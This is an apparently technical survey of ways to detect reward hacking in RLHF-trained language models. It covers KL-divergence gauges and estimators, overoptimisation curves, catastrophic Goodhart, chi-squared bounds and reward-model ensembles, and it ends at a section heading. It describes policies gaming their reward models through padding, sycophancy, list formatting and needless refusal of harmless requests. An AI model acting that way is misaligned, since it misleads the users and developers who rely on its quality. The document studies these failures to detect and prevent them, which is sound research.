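# Detecting reward hacking in RLHF with reward-model uncertainty and information-based measures

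## Reward models, reward hacking and what a detector can see

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness or tone. People cannot grade every answer the model produces during training, so developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. Because the reward model only approximates people's preferences, the language model can learn to raise its score without giving better answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. They have proposed detecting it by measuring how much the language model has changed since this training began, how much several reward models disagree about its answers, how uncertain a single reward model is, or whether the answers look like outliers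 in a compressed representation.

### How RLHF works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the three-stage version of RLHF that became standard, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT.

The first is supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Later training starts from the resulting model.

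In the second stage, reward modelling, the contractors ranked answers instead of writing them. They ranked four to nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI then trained a reward model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Most of the ranked answers came from supervised models, and only some came from models already trained with reinforcement learning.

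The third stage is reinforcement learning, which uses about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The language model, now called the policy, writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

The link between people's choices and the reward model's numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

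P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A one-point lead therefore means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead means 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding five to every score changes none of the probabilities. A raw score of 4 therefore means nothing until someone fixes a zero, which Ouyang and colleagues did by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0. Comparing scores across reward models raises the same problem.

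The third stage usually includes a brake, which rests on the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. This quantity measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from the starting model's:

KL = average, over responses y drawn from the policy, of log( P_policy(y) / P_start(y) )

The KL divergence is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A divergence of one nat means that the policy's responses are, on a geometric average, about 2.7 times as probable under the policy as under the starting model. The training objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where the developer chooses β. Ouyang and colleagues added this penalty to limit overoptimisation of the reward model.

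### The two curves

The proxy reward is the learned reward model's score, which stands in for what people want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the typical pattern, in which the proxy reward and true quality both rise at first, and then true quality drops while the proxy reward keeps rising. The drop can be sudden. Reward hacking, in the broad sense, means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not raise true quality, or that lower it. Overoptimisation is the measurable fall in true quality while the proxy reward continues to rise.

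Reward hacking is hard to define precisely. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They proved that, over the full range of possible policies, practically every proxy is hackable except trivial ones, such as a reward that never varies. The result is a useful warning, but it cannot distinguish a healthy training run from a bad one, because every realistic reward model is hackable in this sense.

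*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) ties the definition of reward hacking to a base policy, which in RLHF is the starting model. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with true reward on the base policy's own responses. Hacking has occurred when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. In the paper's RLHF experiment, the starting model had a true reward of 16.37. Training with no penalty lowered it to 9.16, while training with a well-tuned KL penalty raised it to 16.81. Under this definition, a mediocre result does not count as hacking unless it falls below the base policy. That threshold is late for an alarm, because a developer would want to stop training when quality peaks, and a policy that has since slid halfway back to the starting level is not yet hacking by this standard.

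The "true reward" in that experiment came from another reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had introduced this set-up in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* because collecting enough human labels to draw the second curve costs too much. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which stood in for human labellers and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. On those labels they trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score during training. A gold reward model lets researchers draw the second curve with some extra computation, but it has errors of its own, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that theirs could itself be hacked under enough optimisation pressure.

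Outside such experiments, there is no gold curve. The standard training dashboard shows only the proxy reward and the KL divergence. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that neither curve reveals the fall in quality, which can be seen only by running a separate evaluation. Developers often skip that evaluation or run it only on the final model. A detector would look for the fall during training and be cheaper than human evaluation.

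### Padding, sycophancy and needless refusal

The most familiar hack is padding. Labellers tend to prefer longer answers, so reward models score length highly. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) recounts an experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's gain over supervised fine-tuning. The effect persists in newer models. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that standard training against a length-biased reward lengthened the average answer of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 tokens (word pieces) to 2,343 on a chat benchmark. A modified reward that discouraged length raised the model's score on the same benchmark from 77.2 to 92.8, with answers averaging 1,178 tokens, almost the same length as before training.

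Sycophancy is agreement with the user at the expense of truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people in comparison data from the AI company Anthropic were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how the reward model first learns from the labels a rule of thumb that agreement is good, and optimisation then amplifies agreement, including agreement with false premises. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become excessively flattering.

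Models learn to refuse needlessly when the reward penalizes bad answers heavily and refusals lightly, because declining is then the safe way to score. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers models that process both images and text, lists refusing harmless or ambiguous requests among its main types of hack. An experiment in *InfAlign* (2024) shows how a reward model can learn to favor refusals. The researchers inserted "Sorry, I can't help you with that" at the start of the preferred responses in a harmlessness dataset, then tested the reward models on pairs where the sentence came before the worse response. Ordinary reward models were less accurate on these pairs than models with recalibrated scores, which suggests that they relied more on the sentence and less on the content. Because the researchers created this correlation themselves, the experiment demonstrates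 the mechanism but gives little evidence of how common it is.

### Unfamiliar and familiar exploits

A reward model can predict held-out human choices quite well and still fail as a training target. Liu and colleagues explain that average error is the wrong thing to look at, because optimisation favours the highest-scoring responses, and responses scored too high by mistake are overrepresented among those.

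Gao and colleagues worked out the case where the reward model's errors are pure noise, with a proxy score equal to true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average, Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)) points of true quality. If the two variances are equal, that is half a point. True quality never declines as proxy reward rises, so this kind of noise can explain why a run improves quality less than expected, but not why it makes quality worse.

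Part of the explanation is that training pushes the policy towards responses unlike those the reward model learned from. Gao and colleagues call this extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, if longer answers were better at every length in the comparison data, the reward model would keep rewarding length beyond that range, where longer answers are no longer better. Gao and colleagues expected this mechanism to be the main cause of the downturn in their gold curves. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), also treats it as central. Strong optimisation leads to unfamiliar exploits, which are responses in regions where the evaluator had little training data and superficial features dominate the score.

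Other exploits use answers that resemble the reward model's training data. Informative answers tend to be long, so length can predict quality in the data without causing it. A policy can then write long answers that leave out the information, and these are no longer than many of the training answers. Gao and colleagues call this causal Goodhart. Sycophancy is an even clearer example, because the labellers did prefer the flattering answer and the reward model predicts their choice correctly. Both exploits rely on a bias in the comparison data, so more comparisons from the same labellers would only make the reward model more confident in that bias.

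Real hacks often mix the two. In *Helping or Herding?*, a Google study, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained an assistant by RLHF. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the comparison data were in list form, but after training, roughly 50% of the assistant's answers were. In a summarisation task, where labellers had slightly preferred longer summaries, the policy's summaries doubled in length. Lists are ordinary in answers, so a detector that looked at a single one would have little reason to flag it, and the pattern looks odd only across the whole batch.

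### What uncertainty can reveal

Many proposed detectors measure a reward model's uncertainty, which comes in two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little relevant training data, so more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from people disagreeing or labeling noisily, and it remains even with more data. It is large in RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their trained contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, where random choices would give 50%. The Bradley–Terry formula does not separate the two kinds, so a predicted preference of 50% may mean that people are evenly split or that the reward model has no basis for a prediction.

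Epistemic uncertainty is the useful kind for detecting hacks because it should be high on unfamiliar exploits. Eisenstein and colleagues found some support for this: reward models with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary data increasingly disagreed about a policy's responses as training went on. But they also found that several reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and their agreement then looks like confidence.

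Neither kind of uncertainty need be high on a purely familiar exploit. The data are plentiful and the labellers agree, so the reward model predicts their labels confidently and correctly. A better uncertainty estimate would not help, because the comparisons do not show that flattery swayed the labellers. Detecting this kind of hack requires outside information, such as a list of known biases or a new judgement from someone who does not share them.

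### Three detection questions

"Detecting reward hacking" can mean at least three different tasks, and evidence about one of them is weak evidence about the others.

A detector can try to identify individual hacked responses. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines a hack at this level, as a single action (here, a response to a prompt) whose proxy reward far exceeds its true reward. Testing such a detector requires knowing whether each response is hacked. A good detector would let developers discard or discount hacked responses during training.

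Whether a checkpoint (a copy of the policy saved partway through training) has begun to hack depends on where true quality stops rising and starts to fall. Finding some hacked responses is not enough evidence, because the starting model also produces padded and flattering responses. The test is whether reinforcement learning has made the problem worse. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* makes this comparison against the supervised model. In one run with a small model, the proxy reward rose while an independent measure of correctness fell, and the rate of hacking reached 42.6%. The rate was even higher among the samples on which reinforcement learning had increased the proxy reward.

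A developer choosing between penalty settings only needs to rank the finished policies from best to worst. They don't need an alarm threshold or a judgment about any single response.

How well KL divergence detects reward hacking depends on whether the unit of analysis is a run, a checkpoint or a single response. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it rose steadily throughout reinforcement learning, so within a run it will correlate with any late decline in quality. This correlation does not show when quality peaked, and an average over all responses cannot distinguish a padded response from a good one at the same checkpoint. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, therefore recommends that reports on reward hacking state their unit of analysis and their rule for deciding what counts as an exploit.

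Most of the methods in this field began as ways to prevent hacking. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, observe that existing defences restrain the optimisation, improve the reward model or correct known biases, but do not explicitly detect exploitation as it emerges. The KL penalty is one such defence. To use such a method as a detector, one takes the quantity it uses in the training objective and tests whether its value separates hacked from honest behaviour.

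A signal that works well as a training penalty may not work well as an alarm for reward hacking, and vice versa. A penalty may produce a better final model simply by slowing all change, good and bad, in which case its value would make a poor alarm. A signal that accurately identifies hacked responses may stop doing so once it is added to the reward, because the policy then has a second proxy to exploit. Using a signal as an alarm also requires choosing a threshold and knowing the false-alarm rate, which a penalty does not require.

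## KL divergence from the starting model, as a gauge and as a penalty

KL divergence is a natural first signal to try because RLHF code usually computes it already for the penalty. A policy cannot start hacking without changing its responses, and KL divergence measures how much those responses differ from the starting model's, though not whether they are better.

### Estimating KL from sampled responses

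The definition averages over every response the policy might write, and nobody can enumerate those. Training code uses a sample instead. The policy writes a response, and the code looks up the probability that each model gives to every token in it, given the tokens before. Adding up the tokens' log-ratios gives the log-ratio of the whole response:

log( P_policy(y) / P_start(y) ) = sum over tokens of log( P_policy(token) / P_start(token) )

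Suppose a response has three tokens. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, and the starting model gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4. The log-ratios are 0.69, 0 and −0.29, which add up to about 0.4 nats. Averaging such totals over many responses gives the k1 estimate of the KL divergence. Ouyang and colleagues used this estimate for InstructGPT, according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026).

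k1 is correct on average but noisy, and for a particular response it can be negative, although the true divergence never is. In 2020 John Schulman of OpenAI proposed an alternative, k3. If r is the starting model's probability divided by the policy's, then

k3 = r − 1 − log r

The added term r − 1 averages zero over the policy's own samples, so k3 has the same expected value as k1. It is also never negative. DeepSeekMath, a paper on a mathematical language model, uses k3.

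Schulman's correction keeps the KL estimate from going negative, but it can also make the estimate much noisier. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compared estimators on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive film reviews, whose KL divergence from its starting model was 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, the plain estimate had a standard deviation of 0.16, while Schulman's correction, applied to whole responses, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. Occasional negative reviews caused the problem, because the starting model gave them a much higher probability than the policy did, which made r enormous. Amini and colleagues recommend computing the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary at each token position, using probabilities the models have already produced. This reduced the standard deviation to 0.11.

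Code can also estimate KL correctly but penalise it wrongly. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared subtracting the estimate from the reward, as Ouyang and colleagues did, with adding it to the loss. Adding k1 to the loss has no effect on average, so the logged KL would be accurate but the penalty would not keep the policy close to the starting model. Differentiation treats the sampled response as fixed, which leaves only the gradient of its log-probability, and that gradient averages zero over the policy's samples.

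Shah and colleagues tested these set-ups on maths problems with automatically checked answers. Training was often unstable with k1 in the loss and collapsed with k3 in the reward. It was stable with k3 in the loss, the version popularised by GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), but k1 in the reward gave better results. At β = 0.05, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B scored on average 6% higher on maths tests and 19% higher on science questions unlike the training data when trained with k1 in the reward rather than k3 in the loss. The same β may therefore have restrained two published runs by quite different amounts.

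*Lecture 10* of the RLHF Book, an online textbook, notes that practitioners use the KL curve as a gauge during training, and that a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

### The penalised objective and its optimum

For a single prompt, write π(y) for the policy's probability of response y, π₀(y) for the starting model's, and r(y) for the proxy reward. Training with the penalty tries to maximise

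J(π) = sum over y of π(y) × [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

This problem has an exact solution. Consider the policy

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log( π\*(y) / π₀(y) ) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π from π\*)

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so π\* is the best policy under this objective. It is the starting model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then normalized.

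The exponential makes the optimal policy very sensitive to β. Suppose the starting model gives a particular response one time in a thousand, and that response scores two points more than every other. The optimal policy gives it 0.7% of the time at β = 1, about 5% at β = 0.5, and about 96% at β = 0.2. These figures are the same whether the two points reflect a better answer or a flaw in the reward model, because the formula doesn't include true quality.

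The solution also limits how useful KL is for judging a single response. At the optimum, a response's log-ratio equals its proxy reward divided by β, minus a constant for the prompt. Ranking answers to one prompt by how much the policy has raised their probability would then give the same order as ranking them by proxy reward. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the two rankings differ somewhat, but the log-ratio is still far from an independent check on the proxy reward.

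Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same identity in reverse. It treats β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) as the reward and fits it directly to the human comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### How true quality changes with KL

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure carefully how far a policy can move before quality falls. They used the gold and proxy reward models described earlier, and their policies were GPT-3 models, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters and in some runs 6 billion. They optimised each policy against a proxy either by reinforcement learning, in most runs with no KL penalty, or by best-of-n, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

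Best-of-n does not change the model, but it does change the distribution of responses, and its KL divergence has a formula. Rank the starting model's possible responses by proxy reward on a scale u from 0 to 1. Best-of-n picks a response at rank u with n × u^(n−1) times its original probability. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the responses picked gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

provided ties and repeated responses are negligible. For best-of-16 this is ln 16 − 15/16 = 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. KL grows very slowly with n: best-of-1,000 reaches about 5.9 nats and best-of-60,000 about 10.

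Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence. Near the starting model, doubling a small change in the probabilities roughly quadruples the KL, so d behaves more like an ordinary distance. They set the starting model's gold score to zero and found that two simple curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

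Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the β in the penalty. α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation bends the curve down. The best-of-n formula was proposed from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right very close to the start.

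Setting each slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a gold score of α²/(4β). The score returns to the starting level at d = α/β, twice the peak distance and four times the peak KL. For reinforcement learning, α − β log d − β = 0, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gold score of βd. The score returns to the starting level only at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the peak KL. Laidlaw and colleagues use the starting level as their threshold for hacking.

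The KL at which these formulas peak is hard to use as a stopping point without a gold reward model, because the developer then knows neither α nor β. Small errors in estimating them matter because the peak depends exponentially on α/β. For reinforcement learning, it is at about 55 nats when α/β is 3 and about 148 when α/β is 3.5. The constants also vary with the reward model. In the reinforcement-learning runs, α was nearly the same for all proxy sizes, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew, so the policy could move further from the starting model before reaching the peak. More comparison data helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

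The size of the policy mattered much less. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and improved less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL as the 1.2-billion-parameter policy's. A threshold calibrated on a small policy might therefore work for a larger one trained against the same reward model, though two policy sizes are weak evidence for this.

Fresh labels also move the peak. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of retraining the reward model on new comparisons at k evenly spaced points along the way. If the constants stay the same and the distances between points add up, the final gold score would rise by βd log k. The same total KL would then do less harm because the reward model would have been trained on responses from along the route.

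A similar curve appears without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit in KL. It therefore seems fairly general that quality rises and then falls as KL increases, even if the position of the peak does not transfer.

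### What the KL penalty did to gold reward

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in one set of runs, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on the KL the policy had reached. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a lower KL on the same curve of gold score against KL, much like stopping training sooner. At a given KL, a stronger penalty gave a higher proxy reward but not a higher gold score, so the gap between them widened. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

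This need not conflict with the experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which a well-tuned penalty raised true reward above the starting level while unpenalised training roughly halved it. They compared policies at the end of training, when a penalty that works like early stopping will look much better than a run that was never stopped early. Both results are compatible with a penalty that limits how far the policy moves from the starting model without improving the direction in which it moves.

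### Equal KL, unequal quality

A small example shows why distance alone is not enough. Suppose that 98% of the starting model's answers are ordinary, 1% are excellent and 1% are padded. One policy gives excellent answers half the time, padded ones 1% of the time and ordinary ones 49% of the time. Another gives padded answers half the time, excellent ones 1% and ordinary ones 49%. Both have moved by

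0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.01) + 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.98) ≈ 1.6 nats

The two runs have the same KL divergence from the starting model. If the reward model scored padding highly, their proxy rewards could also be the same, and nothing on the dashboard would distinguish them.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach a similar stage of optimisation or overoptimisation, and they concluded that KL should not be used to compare different methods. They add that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises KL without affecting either score, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding very little KL. An alarm based on KL would therefore give a false positive for the first kind of change and miss the second.

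### Large exploits at almost no KL

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out in *Catastrophic Goodhart* how bad the silent case can get. They write the proxy reward as true utility plus an error and ask how often the starting model's responses have very large errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. Incomes and earthquake sizes are familiar examples.

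Their theorem applies when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model. For any target M and any positive KL limit, however small, some policy stays within the limit and has an average proxy reward above M. If true utility is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the starting model can gain only a tiny amount of utility, so nearly all of the extra reward is error.

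A policy can raise its average reward through responses that have extreme reward errors, even if it produces them very rarely. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², and a policy raises that probability to 10/t. Since each such response has an error above t, the average reward rises by at least about 10. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for a light tail, where the starting probability of exceeding t is e^(−t).

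| Error threshold t | Starting probability (heavy tail) | Policy's probability | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0.60 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 0.01 nats | 10.0 nats |

More extreme exploits require less KL when the reward is heavy-tailed, but exploiting the light-tailed reward in the same way always takes about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that when the reward is light-tailed, limiting KL also limits average reward, and the possible gain in reward approaches zero as KL does.

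Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility is itself light-tailed and has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty leads to optimal policies with arbitrarily high true utility. They say that independence probably fails in practice. It fails, for example, when a reward model overrates long answers, because length is related to quality as well as to the error. The falling gold curves of Gao and colleagues also suggest that real reward models do not meet the theorem's conditions.

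To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They ran both on 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also ran Starling on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are very different from the output of a real starting model.

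They then searched for token sequences that Starling would score unusually high. The best one was so improbable under Llama that using it for 1% of responses would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised average reward by less than 0.03 points. A policy could gain far more reward with the same KL divergence by choosing among ordinary responses.

So catastrophic Goodhart looks like a theoretical danger for these two models. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors without proving it, and a search that finds no low-KL exploit does not rule one out. The theorem also does not imply that reinforcement learning would find the extreme policy. A fairly easy precaution is to log the highest rewards in each batch along with the average, because an exploit like those in the table would barely move the KL curve, but its individual scores would be easy to notice.

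### The chi-squared alternative

KL responds so weakly to these rare exploits because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ² = average, over responses y drawn from the policy, of ( π(y) / π₀(y) ) − 1

In every heavy-tailed row of the table, χ² is about 100. Making the exploit rarer and more extreme no longer makes it cheaper. (An even heavier tail would bring the discount back.)

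Chi-squared also directly limits how much of a gain in proxy reward can be spurious. If a quantity has standard deviation σ over the starting model's responses, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to the new policy can shift its average by at most σ × √χ². This applies to the reward model's error, so error can account for at most that much of the gain. KL and the standard deviation alone don't give such a guarantee.

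Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on true reward. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the starting model's responses, and measure each gain in standard deviations over those same responses. Then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × ( proxy gain − √( (1 − ρ²) × χ² ) )

With ρ = 0.8, χ² = 1 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or half a standard deviation. If χ² rises to 4 while the proxy gain stays the same, the lower bound becomes negative and no longer guarantees an improvement. Whenever the bound is positive, the policy is certainly better than the starting model. The bound could therefore be used to rule out hacking, which is unusual for a detector, but estimating ρ would require enough trustworthy labels on the starting model's responses.

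In practice, the certificate soon stops guaranteeing a true gain as optimization increases. For best-of-16, χ² is about 7.3, and if proxy scores are normally distributed, the expected proxy gain is about 1.8 standard deviations. The bound is then positive only if ρ is above roughly 0.76. If proxy and true reward were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.7, the true gain would be about 1.2 standard deviations, but the bound would not be positive.

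Reinforcement learning usually moves the model much further from its starting point. χ² is always at least e^KL − 1, so the GPT-2 model, with a KL divergence of 6.76 nats, had a χ² of more than 860. Even with ρ = 0.9, the proxy reward would have to rise by about 13 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement.

Chi-squared divergence is more useful as a penalty. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) show in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the error of a reward model fitted to the starting model's responses carries over to a new policy by a factor that grows with the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the new policy and the starting model. If rewards span a range R and the penalty has weight β, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about e^(R/β). Under their penalty, which adds chi-squared to KL,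 the limit is only about 1 + R/β.

Huang and colleagues give an example with four possible responses and n comparisons. A safe response has a true reward of 1/2 and makes up half of the starting model's output. Two rare responses, each with probability 1/(2n), have true rewards of 1 and 0. The fourth also has a true reward of 0 and makes up the rest. The comparisons may well include neither rare response, so the reward model may swap their rewards. If it does, with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the optimal policy under the KL penalty gives the worthless rare response about 96% of the time. Under the combined penalty, the optimal policy gives that response about 0.5% of the time and the safe response nearly all the rest. A larger β would prevent the KL penalty's failure here, but they prove that in a more elaborate version of the example no value of β avoids both overoptimisation and excessive caution.

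They tested the idea by changing one line of DPO and training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4o judging the results against a baseline. The new penalty helped mostly when the training settings were poor. At a standard setting (β = 0.05, one pass through the data), the win rate against the baseline was 56.5% with the new penalty and 55.8% with DPO. After four passes, the rates were 48.0% and 38.0%. With four passes and β cut to 0.005, they were 51.6% and 0.5%.

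The reinforcement-learning results of Laidlaw and colleagues are similar. With the best coefficient for each penalty, the median true reward was 16.94 for chi-squared and 16.81 for KL. That difference is smaller than the variation between random seeds in the KL runs (0.27), although the chi-squared runs varied less (0.07). Their theory also gives a coefficient for the √χ² penalty, equal to the standard deviation of the proxy reward times √(1 − ρ²). *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework.

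For systems that act over many steps, whether the penalty compares only actions or also the states they lead to may matter more than the choice of divergence. In a simulation of insulin treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy that gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, yet lets glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in actions, with either KL or chi-squared divergence, did not improve on the base policy. Penalising changes in the patient's states together with the actions improved on it a great deal with both divergences. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot answering one prompt, but they may differ for a language-model agent that uses tools over a long task.

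### Does staying close make later training safer?

KL penalties are based on the idea that a policy is less prone to reward hacking when it stays close to its starting model. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report the opposite for two-stage training. They first trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on a general preference dataset, using β values of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379, where a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting model. They then trained each version online on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the reward. They used exact-answer accuracy as the true reward.

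Sahoo and colleagues measure hacking by dividing the proxy reward and the true reward each by its initial size, subtracting the true from the proxy, and summing the positive gaps over the run. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, with the highest following the most conservative first stage. Their explanation is that conservative training makes the policy's responses less varied, and online training then concentrates on the reward models' blind spots.

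The evidence for this is weak. Three runs will come out in increasing order by chance one time in six. β also scaled the online KL penalty, so the runs differed in both stages. The gap was negative for most of training, which means the proxy had risen less than accuracy relative to where each began. In the low-β run it reached −3 million, which suggests division by a starting value close to zero. The total excludes negative gaps, so these swings don't affect it.

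The proposed mechanism is also poorly supported. After DPO, all three policies had almost the same entropy (a measure of how varied their next-token choices are), between 0.81 and 0.82. According to the main text, entropy falls as β grows, but according to the proof in the appendix, it rises. The formula for the penalised optimum also makes a rise more plausible, since a small β concentrates probability on the highest-scoring responses.

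A cautious first stage could make a later one riskier, but this experiment does not establish that. It does show a practical problem with using KL as a gauge. Sahoo and colleagues measured how far each policy moved from its DPO checkpoint during online training, so the KL began at zero in all three runs, however much the first stage had already changed the policy.

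## Disagreement among several reward models

KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, but not whether the reward model is still reliable on the policy's responses. Reward-model ensembles try to address this by having several reward models score the same response and using the spread of their scores to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Models trained on the same comparisons should agree where those comparisons provide enough evidence to judge a response, but their scores should vary more on unfamiliar responses, where they depend more on random differences in training.

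### Making the members differ

Two reward models trained from the same initial weights on the same data in the same order would be practically identical, so the developer has to vary something. The easiest thing to vary is the fine-tuning seed. Developers usually build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its last layer with a new one that outputs a single number. The seed sets the random initial weights of that layer and the order of the training data.

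Ensemble members can also learn from different data. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) randomly dropped each comparison or counted it twice, with equal probability and separately for each member, so each member learned from about half of the comparisons.

Another option, which takes more compute, is to vary the pretraining seed. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the language model T5 five times, changing only the random initial weights and the sample of web text, and built reward models on all five.

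Full copies of a reward model take a lot of memory. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares three ensemble designs. If the language model has M parameters and the scoring layer has L, then k separate reward models need k(M + L) parameters. If the members share one language model and have only their own scoring layers, or heads, the total is M + kL. The intermediate design also gives each member a low-rank adapter with A parameters, for a total of M + kL + kA.

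A low-rank adapter freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices to it. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries, while an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536. When Zhang and colleagues trained only adapters, the results were poor because the underlying model had never learned to predict rewards. They therefore fine-tuned the whole model on one dataset first and then trained the adapters on another, so the ensemble members shared most of their training.

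Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that ensemble members with ordinary LoRA adapters were too alike to give useful uncertainty estimates. They added a training term that makes the adapters differ more. Stacking the matrices of identical adapters gives a matrix with the rank of a single adapter, while stacking unrelated ones gives a much higher rank. Rank is hard to optimise directly, so the term uses the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values instead. This makes the weights differ, but models with quite different weights can still make the same mistakes.

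### Putting the scores on a common scale

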